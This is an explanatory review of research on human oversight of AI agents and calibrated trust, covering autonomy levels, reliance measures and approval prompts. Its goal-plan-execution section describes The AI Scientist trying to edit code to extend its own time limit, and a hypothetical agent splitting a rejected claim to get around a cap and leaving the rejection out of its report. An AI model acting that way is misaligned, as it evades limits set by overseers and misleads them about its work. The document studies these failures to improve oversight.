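# Designing Human-AI and AI-AI Interaction for Oversight and Trust

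## What oversight of a working AI system consists of

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring the system and intervening in its work to reduce the risk of harm. The problem is older than current AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces it through decades of research on automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The kind of system that people supervise has changed. An autopilot holds a course that the crew has set, whereas an *agent* is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to reach a goal that someone gave it. That person may have only a rough idea beforehand of what the steps will be. The *overseer* is whoever monitors the agent and can correct or stop it, often the user.

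### The parts of an agent

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained AI system that interprets the request and works out what to do. The harness is the instructions and limits the model operates under. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or a calendar. The environment is the product and computer the agent runs on, and the files and websites it can reach.

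For example, an employee returns from a business trip and asks an agent to file expense claims from photographs of receipts. The agent's model plans to transcribe each photograph, extract the amount and vendor, pick a category, and submit the claim through the company's system. Each action the agent takes through software, such as opening a photograph or submitting a form, is a *tool call*. After each call, the agent reads the result and adjusts what it does next. Suppose the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap or what other rules might apply, so it pauses and asks whether it may fetch the expenses policy from the shared drive. The employee agrees, and the agent revises its plan to follow the policy and continues. At the end, it reports which claims it filed. The *trace* is the record of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results during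 the task.

Each part is also a place to set a limit. The harness can require the agent to flag any amount over a hundred dollars, or to ask before every submission. Without the submission tool, the agent can read a receipt but not file it. On a laptop inside the company network, it can reach data that it could not reach from a personal phone. Anthropic argues that policy debate concentrates on the model, while a well-trained model can still cause trouble through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. The technical point seems right, though Anthropic sells such agents, and dividing them up this way also spreads responsibility to the customers who choose the tools and permissions.

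### Before, during and after

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) names three points at which a person can enter this process: steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. The primer, written for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology lab whose members test how well agents do ordinary lab tasks.

Steering happens before the work starts and consists of configuration and guidance. The employee can configure the agent by restricting it to one folder, capping the number of tool calls or requiring approval before anything goes to the finance department. The employee can also guide it, for example by correcting its plan or explaining that the Tuesday dinner belongs to a different project. Real-time monitoring happens while the agent runs, and includes watching its actions, answering its questions and stopping it. Post-hoc auditing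 happens afterwards, when the employee compares the filed claims with the photographs and, if something looks odd, reads the trace to find out how it happened.

A person who enters later can see more of what the system has done but can prevent less of it. By the time of an audit, the company may already have paid the claim. Steering avoids that, but it requires the user to foresee what could go wrong, which Passi and Singh observed is awkward in practice. The biologists argued over how much of the scientific method to write into an agent's instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to fill in the method with its own assumptions, but very detailed ones risked doing the interesting part of the work for it, and a user who has to spell out every detail gains little from delegating.

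### How goal, plan and execution drift apart

People have always delegated actions to machines, but a user of an agent also delegates discretion over how to carry out the task. Passi and Singh call the resulting space between the request and the agent's actions the *goal-plan-execution gap*.

An agent's actions can diverge from what the user wanted at two points. The first is when the model turns the goal into a plan. "File my expenses" doesn't specify whether to include the minibar, for example, so the model has to decide, rightly or wrongly. The second is when the agent changes the plan because it encounters unreadable photographs, error messages or rules that nobody mentioned. If a hotel claim is rejected for exceeding the cap, the agent could split the bill into two smaller claims, each under the cap. The system would accept both, and the final report could truthfully list two filed claims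 without mentioning the rejected one.

That example is hypothetical, but agents have done similar things. In 2024 Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, an agent meant to automate research from idea to written paper. Passi and Singh recount that when its experiments ran past a time limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster.

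In a subtler case from the biology laboratory, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead took one fly with plentiful data and used it to represent all the others. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the true group average, so the result fell within the tolerance and passed the test. The lead researcher described it as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Checking only the output would not have revealed the mistake. Another of the laboratory's tasks carried the risk of an even smaller error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, while the code still runs without an error and the plot looks plausible.

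Passi and Singh chose these cases to illustrate a mechanism and give no figure for how often it occurs. They expect better agents to fail less often, but still to fail sometimes. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent when nearly everything goes well. If so, improving the model does not by itself make the overseer's job easier.

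### What counts as human oversight

Gaube and colleagues give the fullest definition, describing human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines oversight more briefly as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while they run, to mitigate risk. One working group at the seminar added that training, interface design and organisational conditions make oversight possible but are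 not themselves oversight.

All this requires more than a "human in the loop", meaning a person in the workflow who approves the system's output. (A human "on the loop" monitors the process and can step in.) Having a person in that position guarantees very little. An employee who approves a batch of claims without seeing any receipts is in the loop but barely reduces the risk of a wrong claim. Passi and Singh similarly complain that builders of current products find it easier to add a confirmation prompt than to design a usable account of what the agent has done.

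The definitions differ on how far oversight extends. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts a single output, as when the employee stops a wrong claim. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across outputs. A software team might discover that the agent has miscategorised taxi fares for months and change its instructions. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly, and treats monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions as separate duties that an overseer may also have. The wider definition looks more useful for agents, since some faults, such as a bias against certain claimants, may only become visible across many cases.

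At a minimum, oversight requires people to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, which Gaube and colleagues call handover. Error detection is more demanding because people must notice that an output is wrong when the system gives no sign of trouble. The most demanding standard is synergy, where people override wrong outputs and accept right ones well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. Synergy requires *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand.

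### The conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh name four components of effective oversight. Users need adequate *knowledge* of what the system can and cannot do and how it tends to fail. They need sufficient *observation* of its actions, including intermediate steps and assumptions. They need meaningful *control*, for instance over which tools it may use. They also need to be able to make a timely *intervention* by pausing the system, redirecting it or undoing its work before errors compound.

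Sterz and colleagues had developed their own four conditions two years earlier for high-risk AI systems in general, drawing on philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. Langer and colleagues adopted these conditions in the Dagstuhl report.

- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with a stop button that does not work.
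- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on an action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

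Knowledge and observation together make up epistemic access. Separating them helps with agents because a user can have one without the other. The employee may know that models misread handwritten totals and still be unable to see which total this agent read. Control corresponds to causal power. Intervention is harder to place. It needs causal power, and the word "timely" parallels a remark by Sterz and colleagues that an override available for only a split second may leave the overseer with no causal power. But Passi and Singh also say that intervention depends on the other three components, so it is more the act that the conditions support than another condition. Gaube and colleagues make a similar division, tying monitoring to epistemic access and intervention to causal influence.

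Passi and Singh's four components do not include self-control or fitting intentions, although their advice to employers to give overseers time, training and authority touches on both. Oversight can fail even with all four components in place. For example, an employee may understand the agent, see every step and be able to stop it at will, but want the inflated dinner claim to go through. Sterz and colleagues describe a related conflict in hiring, where the same manager has to find the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them. Interface designers can do little about bad faith, but they may be able to reduce indifference. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and the psychology of work design, suggests that a motivating and satisfying oversight job makes fitting intentions more likely.

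Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They also argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This is a proposed definition, not an empirical finding, and it deliberately leaves open how much of each condition is enough, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool have different requirements. In practice, it can be used as a checklist. Gaube and colleagues turned their own framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what exposed a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave the job to the other. Identifying that risk on paper is useful, but it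 is far from evidence that harm went down.

### Five roles for the user

How much of this an overseer can do depends on the role the agent's design gives the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role. The last column of the table below applies these roles to the expenses task.

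| Level and role | Controls the user needs | Filing expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Full control of the workflow; the agent acts only on request or after the user accepts a suggestion | The employee fills in the forms and asks the agent to suggest a category |
| 2. Collaborator | An editable plan, shared work in progress, and the ability to take over at any time | The agent handles the taxis, the employee the client dinners, in one shared draft |
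| 3. Consultant | Ways to comment, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps no direct takeover | The agent does the filing and asks which project to charge |
| 4. Approver | A say in which actions need approval; requests for passwords, obstacles and consequential steps | The agent comes back only for a login or a final sign-off |
| 5. Observer | An activity log and an emergency off-switch | The agent files everything and the employee can read the log |

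Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe how the same model, with the same tools on the same computer, would behave at each level of autonomy when asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the points at which it involves the user change. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. People therefore need not supervise a model less because it is more capable.

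Feng and colleagues accept, however, that an agent's capability influences its autonomy, and their proposed test for assigning autonomy levels shows how. An evaluator first runs the agent on benchmark tasks without help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent's success rate reaches a chosen threshold. An agent that reaches the threshold alone counts as level 5. A weaker model needs more help to reach it, so the test measures capability along with design. It is more defensible to say that capability limits how much autonomy makes sense for a task, and that the developer chooses within that limit. The market also puts pressure on that choice because, as Passi and Singh point out, it often rewards seamless completion over work that people can inspect.

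Moving up the levels also removes some of the conditions for effective oversight. The approver sees only what the agent brings forward, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at that level. A related problem is *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that follows many approval prompts. The observer's only remaining causal power is the off-switch, which cannot recall a claim already sent. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for closed environments where mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and for work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

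### When agents direct other agents

For Feng and colleagues, the user in these roles is any entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request, so a chatbot that puts a question to a specialised medical agent is that agent's user. An agent that divides up a task is an *orchestrator*, and an agent that receives one part of it is a *subagent*. For a long trip, an orchestrator might send the hotel bills to one subagent and the taxi receipts to another, then merge the results. Each subagent has its own small gap between goal and execution, and communication between agents can also fail. Passi and Singh mention agents that don't ask for information they need, or that pass on incomplete information. They also give the example of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator works with four specialised agents that write code, run it, handle files and browse the web. When researchers asked it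 which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east, the five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to produce the answer. An overseer who wants epistemic access to such a system has to follow what the agents pass to one another as well as what they report to people. Gaube and colleagues doubt that real-time oversight is always feasible here, and suggest that multi-agent systems may also need containment, with guardrails in place before deployment.

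## Calibrated trust: what it is, how it is measured and what changes it

Researchers have mostly studied calibrated trust in a simpler setting than agent work, in which an AI system gives one piece of advice and a person decides whether to take it. For example, an employee might classify a dinner as a travel expense, see the system suggest client entertainment, and then choose between the two.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

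The usual definitions of trust and reliance go back to a 2004 paper on automation by Lee and See. They define *trust* as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. *Reliance* is what the person then does. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that trust does not always determine reliance. A bank customer may distrust an adviser but still decide that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. Perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance.

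A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in their behaviour.

### Why raising trust is the wrong goal

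Much earlier research tried to maximise trust or acceptance, which makes sense only if the advice is always right. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer alone but misses it after following incorrect AI advice. More trust would make this mistake more likely. Lee and See counted both misuse and disuse of automation as inappropriate reliance.

The goal also depends on whose interests the designer serves. A financial adviser on commission wants clients to accept every recommendation, good or bad, but an employer who buys an AI system for its staff wants the staff to reject the bad ones. Even if the system is better than its user on average, a user who always follows it cannot do better than the system alone.

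If a system's errors are random, users can't pick out its wrong answers, so they should always follow it when it is more accurate than they are on average and never when it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only if some errors are systematic, meaning that they follow a pattern a person can recognise, such as a tendency to misread handwritten totals. Much of the disagreement about how much a human overseer adds stems from differing views of how recognisable the errors are.

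### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by having a person decide, see the AI's advice, and decide again. Without the first decision, a researcher cannot tell whether someone accepted correct advice because they judged it well or because they already agreed with it. The measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the two formulas with each term defined. In words, they are:

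- *Relative AI reliance* = (cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched) ÷ (all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right)
- *Relative self-reliance* = (cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm) ÷ (all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong)

Both run from 0 to 1, and an ideal user scores 1 on each.

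Suppose an employee and the system disagree about 60 expense claims. In 40 of them, the employee is wrong and the system is right. The employee switches to the system's answer in 30 of these, so relative AI reliance is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. In the other 20, the employee is right and the system is wrong. The employee keeps their own answer in 8 of these, so relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40. In the remaining 12, the employee gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.

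A single average would give this employee 38 good decisions out of 60, or 63 percent. A colleague who switches in 23 of the 40 cases and holds firm in 15 of the 20 would get the same average, but with separate scores of 0.575 and 0.75. The two need opposite kinds of help, because the first accepts too much advice and the second passes up good advice. The separate scores also show that the first employee does little to distinguish good advice from bad, following it 75 percent of the time when it is right and 60 percent when it is wrong.

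This happens with real data too. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that included example cases, explanations that listed the features behind the AI's decision, and no explanation. Examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3 to 32.9 percent compared with feature lists, but lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0 to 24.6 percent compared with no explanation. These intervals are wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain, but the effects go in opposite directions and would partly cancel in an average.

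Researchers have not agreed on this way of scoring. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds three main approaches in the literature, and little research on whether they are valid across domains. The approaches also use different terms for the same case. When a person who was wrong switches to correct advice, one approach calls this "correct AI reliance" and another calls it "beneficial over-reliance".

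### Why the measures fit agents badly

Someone who delegates a task to an agent usually hasn't worked out an answer first. Requiring one would defeat the purpose of delegating and would probably change the behaviour under study. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had participants answer before seeing any advice because people who see the advice straight away have less reason to engage, which can produce artificially high over-reliance. If so, users who see only an agent's finished work may rely on it more than these experiments suggest.

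The formulas also assume that someone can judge whether the advice was right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard for agents because an agent may reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route, or produce an outcome that looks acceptable but violates an unwritten constraint. The biology agent that used one fruit fly to represent the whole group would have counted as giving correct advice.

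A single task can also involve several decisions about whether to rely on an agent. A user may accept its plan, correct one figure and discard the email it drafted. Bo and colleagues think the measures can extend to any task where some outcomes are clearly better than others, such as writing code that must compile or planning a trip that must meet certain requirements. They concede that open-ended work needs more careful definitions of agreement, reliance and correctness. A researcher could score only the decisions that have known answers, such as the category of each expense claim, but that would leave out the choices nobody thought to check.

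### How readily people accept wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Bo and colleagues recently examined its extent with a large language model in an experiment with 400 people recruited online. Each participant had to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimate the number of beans in jars shown in two photographs. After giving a first answer, participants saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong.

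On those questions, participants who saw the ordinary advice followed it in 66 percent of disagreements where it was correct and 56 percent where it was wrong. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36.0 percent before the advice to 46.1 percent after it. It would have reached 62.1 percent if participants had always chosen the correct answer when either their own answer or the advice was right. On the jars, the advice did not help. The average error was 45.7 percent of the true count before the advice and 47.0 percent after it. Choosing the closer of the two estimates each time would have reduced the error to 29.0 percent.

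In the 56 percent figure, Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues' relative self-reliance only includes people who started out right. Most participants started out wrong, so the figure does not mean that the model talked 56 percent of people out of a correct answer. The questions contained everything needed to reject the bad advice, so accepting it fits the definition of automation bias. But someone who doesn't understand a question may reasonably defer to a fluent explanation, particularly when only a possible 26-cent bonus is at stake. The result probably reflects both automation bias and an inability to judge the advice.

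### Warnings, highlighted words and withheld answers

Bo and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the ordinary advice or to one of three modified versions. The first added a fixed disclaimer reminding people to verify the information. The second highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The third argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out. The table gives the results for the logic questions. The last column shows the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, so 1 means people follow both equally often.

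| Version of the advice | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Withheld answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and withholding both made people reject significantly more wrong advice. They also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, although that effect was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, which is surprising for such a crude intervention. The evidence for this is thin. Of the twelve comparisons on this ratio, including those on the jar task, it was the only one to reach significance (p = 0.04). Each participant also saw the disclaimer only a few times, and Bo and colleagues suspect that people would learn to ignore it.

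On the jar task, nothing improved the ratio. Here the researchers measured the *weight of advice*, which is (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). A weight of 0 means the person kept their own number, and 1 means they adopted the model's. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, people who saw the ordinary version relied on unhelpful advice 85 percent of the time. Withholding the final number cut this to 57 percent, but reliance on helpful advice also fell, from 91 to 67 percent. Without that number, participants had to do a small calculation to find the model's recommendation, and many may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

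Withholding the answer resembles *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, for example by imposing a delay or asking for their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with AI advice in 2021. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which reviews the research since then, gives cognitive forcing as an example of a method that reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Bo and colleagues' results mostly fit that description. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile for an overseer when a wrong acceptance does far more harm than a wrong refusal, as with an irreversible payment, but it makes less sense for a task like sorting taxi receipts.

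Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to how well they had done. On the logic questions, it rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the model than after a right one. The disclaimer group was the only one in which following bad advice raised confidence less than following good advice. An overseer who checks further only when unsure would therefore miss many cases that need checking.

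### What a model knows and what its users think it knows

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these carry some information about whether its answer is right. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information does not reach users. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for short trivia questions.

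They looked at two properties of confidence, which are easy to confuse:

- *Calibration* is whether stated confidence matches accuracy. If someone gives 80 percent to a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. Steyvers and colleagues sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.
- *Discrimination* is whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

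A weather forecaster who predicts a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

The models' internal confidence scored between 0.746 and 0.781 on discrimination. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.589 and 0.602, only slightly better than guessing. They were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of that overestimation. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only about half of the multiple-choice questions, probably less often than participants expected.

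A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was long, short, or limited to that statement. Hedged wording lowered people's confidence for every model. Longer explanations raised it but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the statement alone). The length of an agent's report is therefore weak evidence that the report is correct.

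The obvious remedy is for the model to hedge when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the ratings where the wording a participant saw matched the model's confidence. People's calibration and discrimination were both better in this subset. But this was a simulation, and no group of participants used a model that hedged consistently, so the experiment cannot show whether people would learn to rely on the hedges or stop noticing them over time.

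### Explanations

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help, even though they might let a person check the AI's reasoning. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated five earlier studies and found positive, negative and null effects, sometimes for different types of explanation within the same study. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier work has found that long written explanations supporting an AI's prediction cause over-reliance, because people tend to believe plausible text without checking whether it is accurate or coherent.

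A newer experiment suggests how explanations can improve decisions on average without helping people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested adding written explanations to a single combined recommendation and to separate recommendations for each type of data. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in the first case and 3.8 in the second. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. People corrected wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not significant. If an explanation makes people slightly more willing to follow a system that is usually right, they will make better decisions on average without catching more of its errors.

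Reliance also seems to depend on which material people use. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations reported relying on the system more, and those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at evidence. Still, it fits the suggestion by Bo and colleagues that designers should help people verify a recommendation, which doesn't require making the whole system transparent. For the expenses agent, that would mean putting the receipt next to the claimed amount instead of adding a paragraph about how the agent chose the category.

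Agreeing with an AI may carry its own risk. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The standard measures would not detect this because they exclude cases where the person and the AI agree.

### Whether people and AI do better together

If people relied on AI appropriately, the two together should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested whether they do by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g =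 −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination of the two outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The paper illustrates this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Combining people and AI led to losses on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating content showed a gain (g = 0.19), but it was too uncertain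 to distinguish from zero. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, is a meta-analysis restricted to generative AI, in which AI agents search for studies, screen them and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and the results were similar to those from 2024. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second number comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so the individual figures are less reliable than those of a conventional review, although their agreement with the 2024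 findings is some reassurance.

*AutoAnalysis* does differ on explanations, which were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This correlation across studies is exploratory, and it would also be expected if explanations mainly made people follow advice more often, since following a good model more often improves on working alone. Giving people and AI different subtasks was associated with better results on both comparisons. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the earlier review had tried a fixed division of this kind.

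These results are a problem for human oversight because, as models improve, a person's veto lowers average accuracy on more tasks. An overseer who slightly lowers accuracy on routine claims may still be worth having if they stop one disastrous payment. Experiments that score average performance on short tasks are badly suited to detecting how often people catch such rare, serious errors, so they can't settle how much a veto is worth. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation for some work. In those cases, the relevant comparison is between a person using AI and a person working alone.

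### Showing measured reliability instead of stated confidence

An agent's confidence has to cover a whole task, not just one answer, and the agent's own estimate may not be good enough. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 tasks with verified answer keys from τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk. They ran each task five times and asked the agents to rate their own confidence when they finished.

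Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on the customer service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent's stated confidence may therefore be accurate on average and still give its user little idea which results to check.

Rabanser and colleagues propose a wider profile of twelve metrics, measured through repeated tests and grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of these, *outcome consistency*, can distinguish agents with the same success rate. It takes the share p of runs in which an agent completes a given task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages this over all tasks. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, while a task it completes in three runs out of five scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Two agents can both succeed 60 percent of the time, one by always completing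 the same 60 percent of tasks and the other by completing every task in three runs out of five. An overseer can learn which tasks the first agent fails, but the second agent's failures are close to random and so hard to predict. Consistency remained low in all the models tested, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it.

Since an agent's statements about its own confidence can mislead, Rabanser and colleagues ask whether people would trust agents more accurately if they saw reliability estimates derived from such tests. A user might read that the agent completes this type of claim correctly in 19 out of 20 runs, instead of reading the agent's own report that it is "95 percent confident" about the current claim. They leave this question to future research and did no user study. It is also unclear which format would work best. They list numerical probabilities, high, medium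 and low labels, and behaviour such as asking a clarifying question when the agent is unsure.

There are reasons for doubt even before anyone runs the study. A profile describes a type of task, so the employee can use it to decide how often to check but not which claim to check. It also depends on the tests used to produce it. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, with one set of tools and instructions for each, and they say a different set-up could give a different profile. An agent connected to a company's own expenses system is a different set-up, and the profile could change again with every model update.

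Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability matters less when a person reviews an agent's output before it takes effect, because the person can catch errors. That depends on how well people review. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who had just worked through the question themselves still accepted more than half of the wrong advice they disagreed with.

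## Approval prompts, plan review and the agent's own questions

An agent's work can pause for a person in three ways. The software that runs the agent can prompt for approval before an action, the person can interrupt, or the agent can decide to ask a question. Most of the data on these pauses come from coding agents, because software developers were the first to use agents in large numbers.

### What the person sees and has to judge

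An *approval prompt* halts the agent until the person allows or refuses one action. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, as the company's *Choose a permission mode* explains. The person has to judge, often with little information, whether the action is safe and belongs to the task. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval designs, most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. ChatGPT Actions and, by default, the agent Manus ask for permission without giving any context.

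Even an exact description of the action may not be enough for a user to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send a file called report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. But the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, and the user can discover this only by connecting the request to an earlier step.

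In *plan review*, the person reads, edits and approves the agent's intended steps before it starts. They have to judge whether the approach is right without seeing any results. Claude Code offers this as Plan Mode, and the coding agent Devin also asks the person to approve a plan rather than each step.

Someone who interrupts an agent gets no prompt, so they have to be watching and notice on their own that something is wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by their apparent reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

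When the agent asks a question, the person only has to answer it, without having to detect a problem first. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of its stops). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21 percent), clarify a vague request (13 percent), ask for a password or other access (12 percent), or get approval for an action (11 percent). But the user learns nothing about the choices the agent made without asking. Claude did the sorting for both sets of figures, so the percentages are approximate.

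### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Sixty-two percent of users had either switched the prompts off at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

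Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click through without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because most prompts concern routine actions. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different software library. The 39 percent suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they find dangers in them.

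For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee, under pressure to deliver within three hours, said he would read nothing and ship whatever passed a test. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures are probably worse. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study, found that only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

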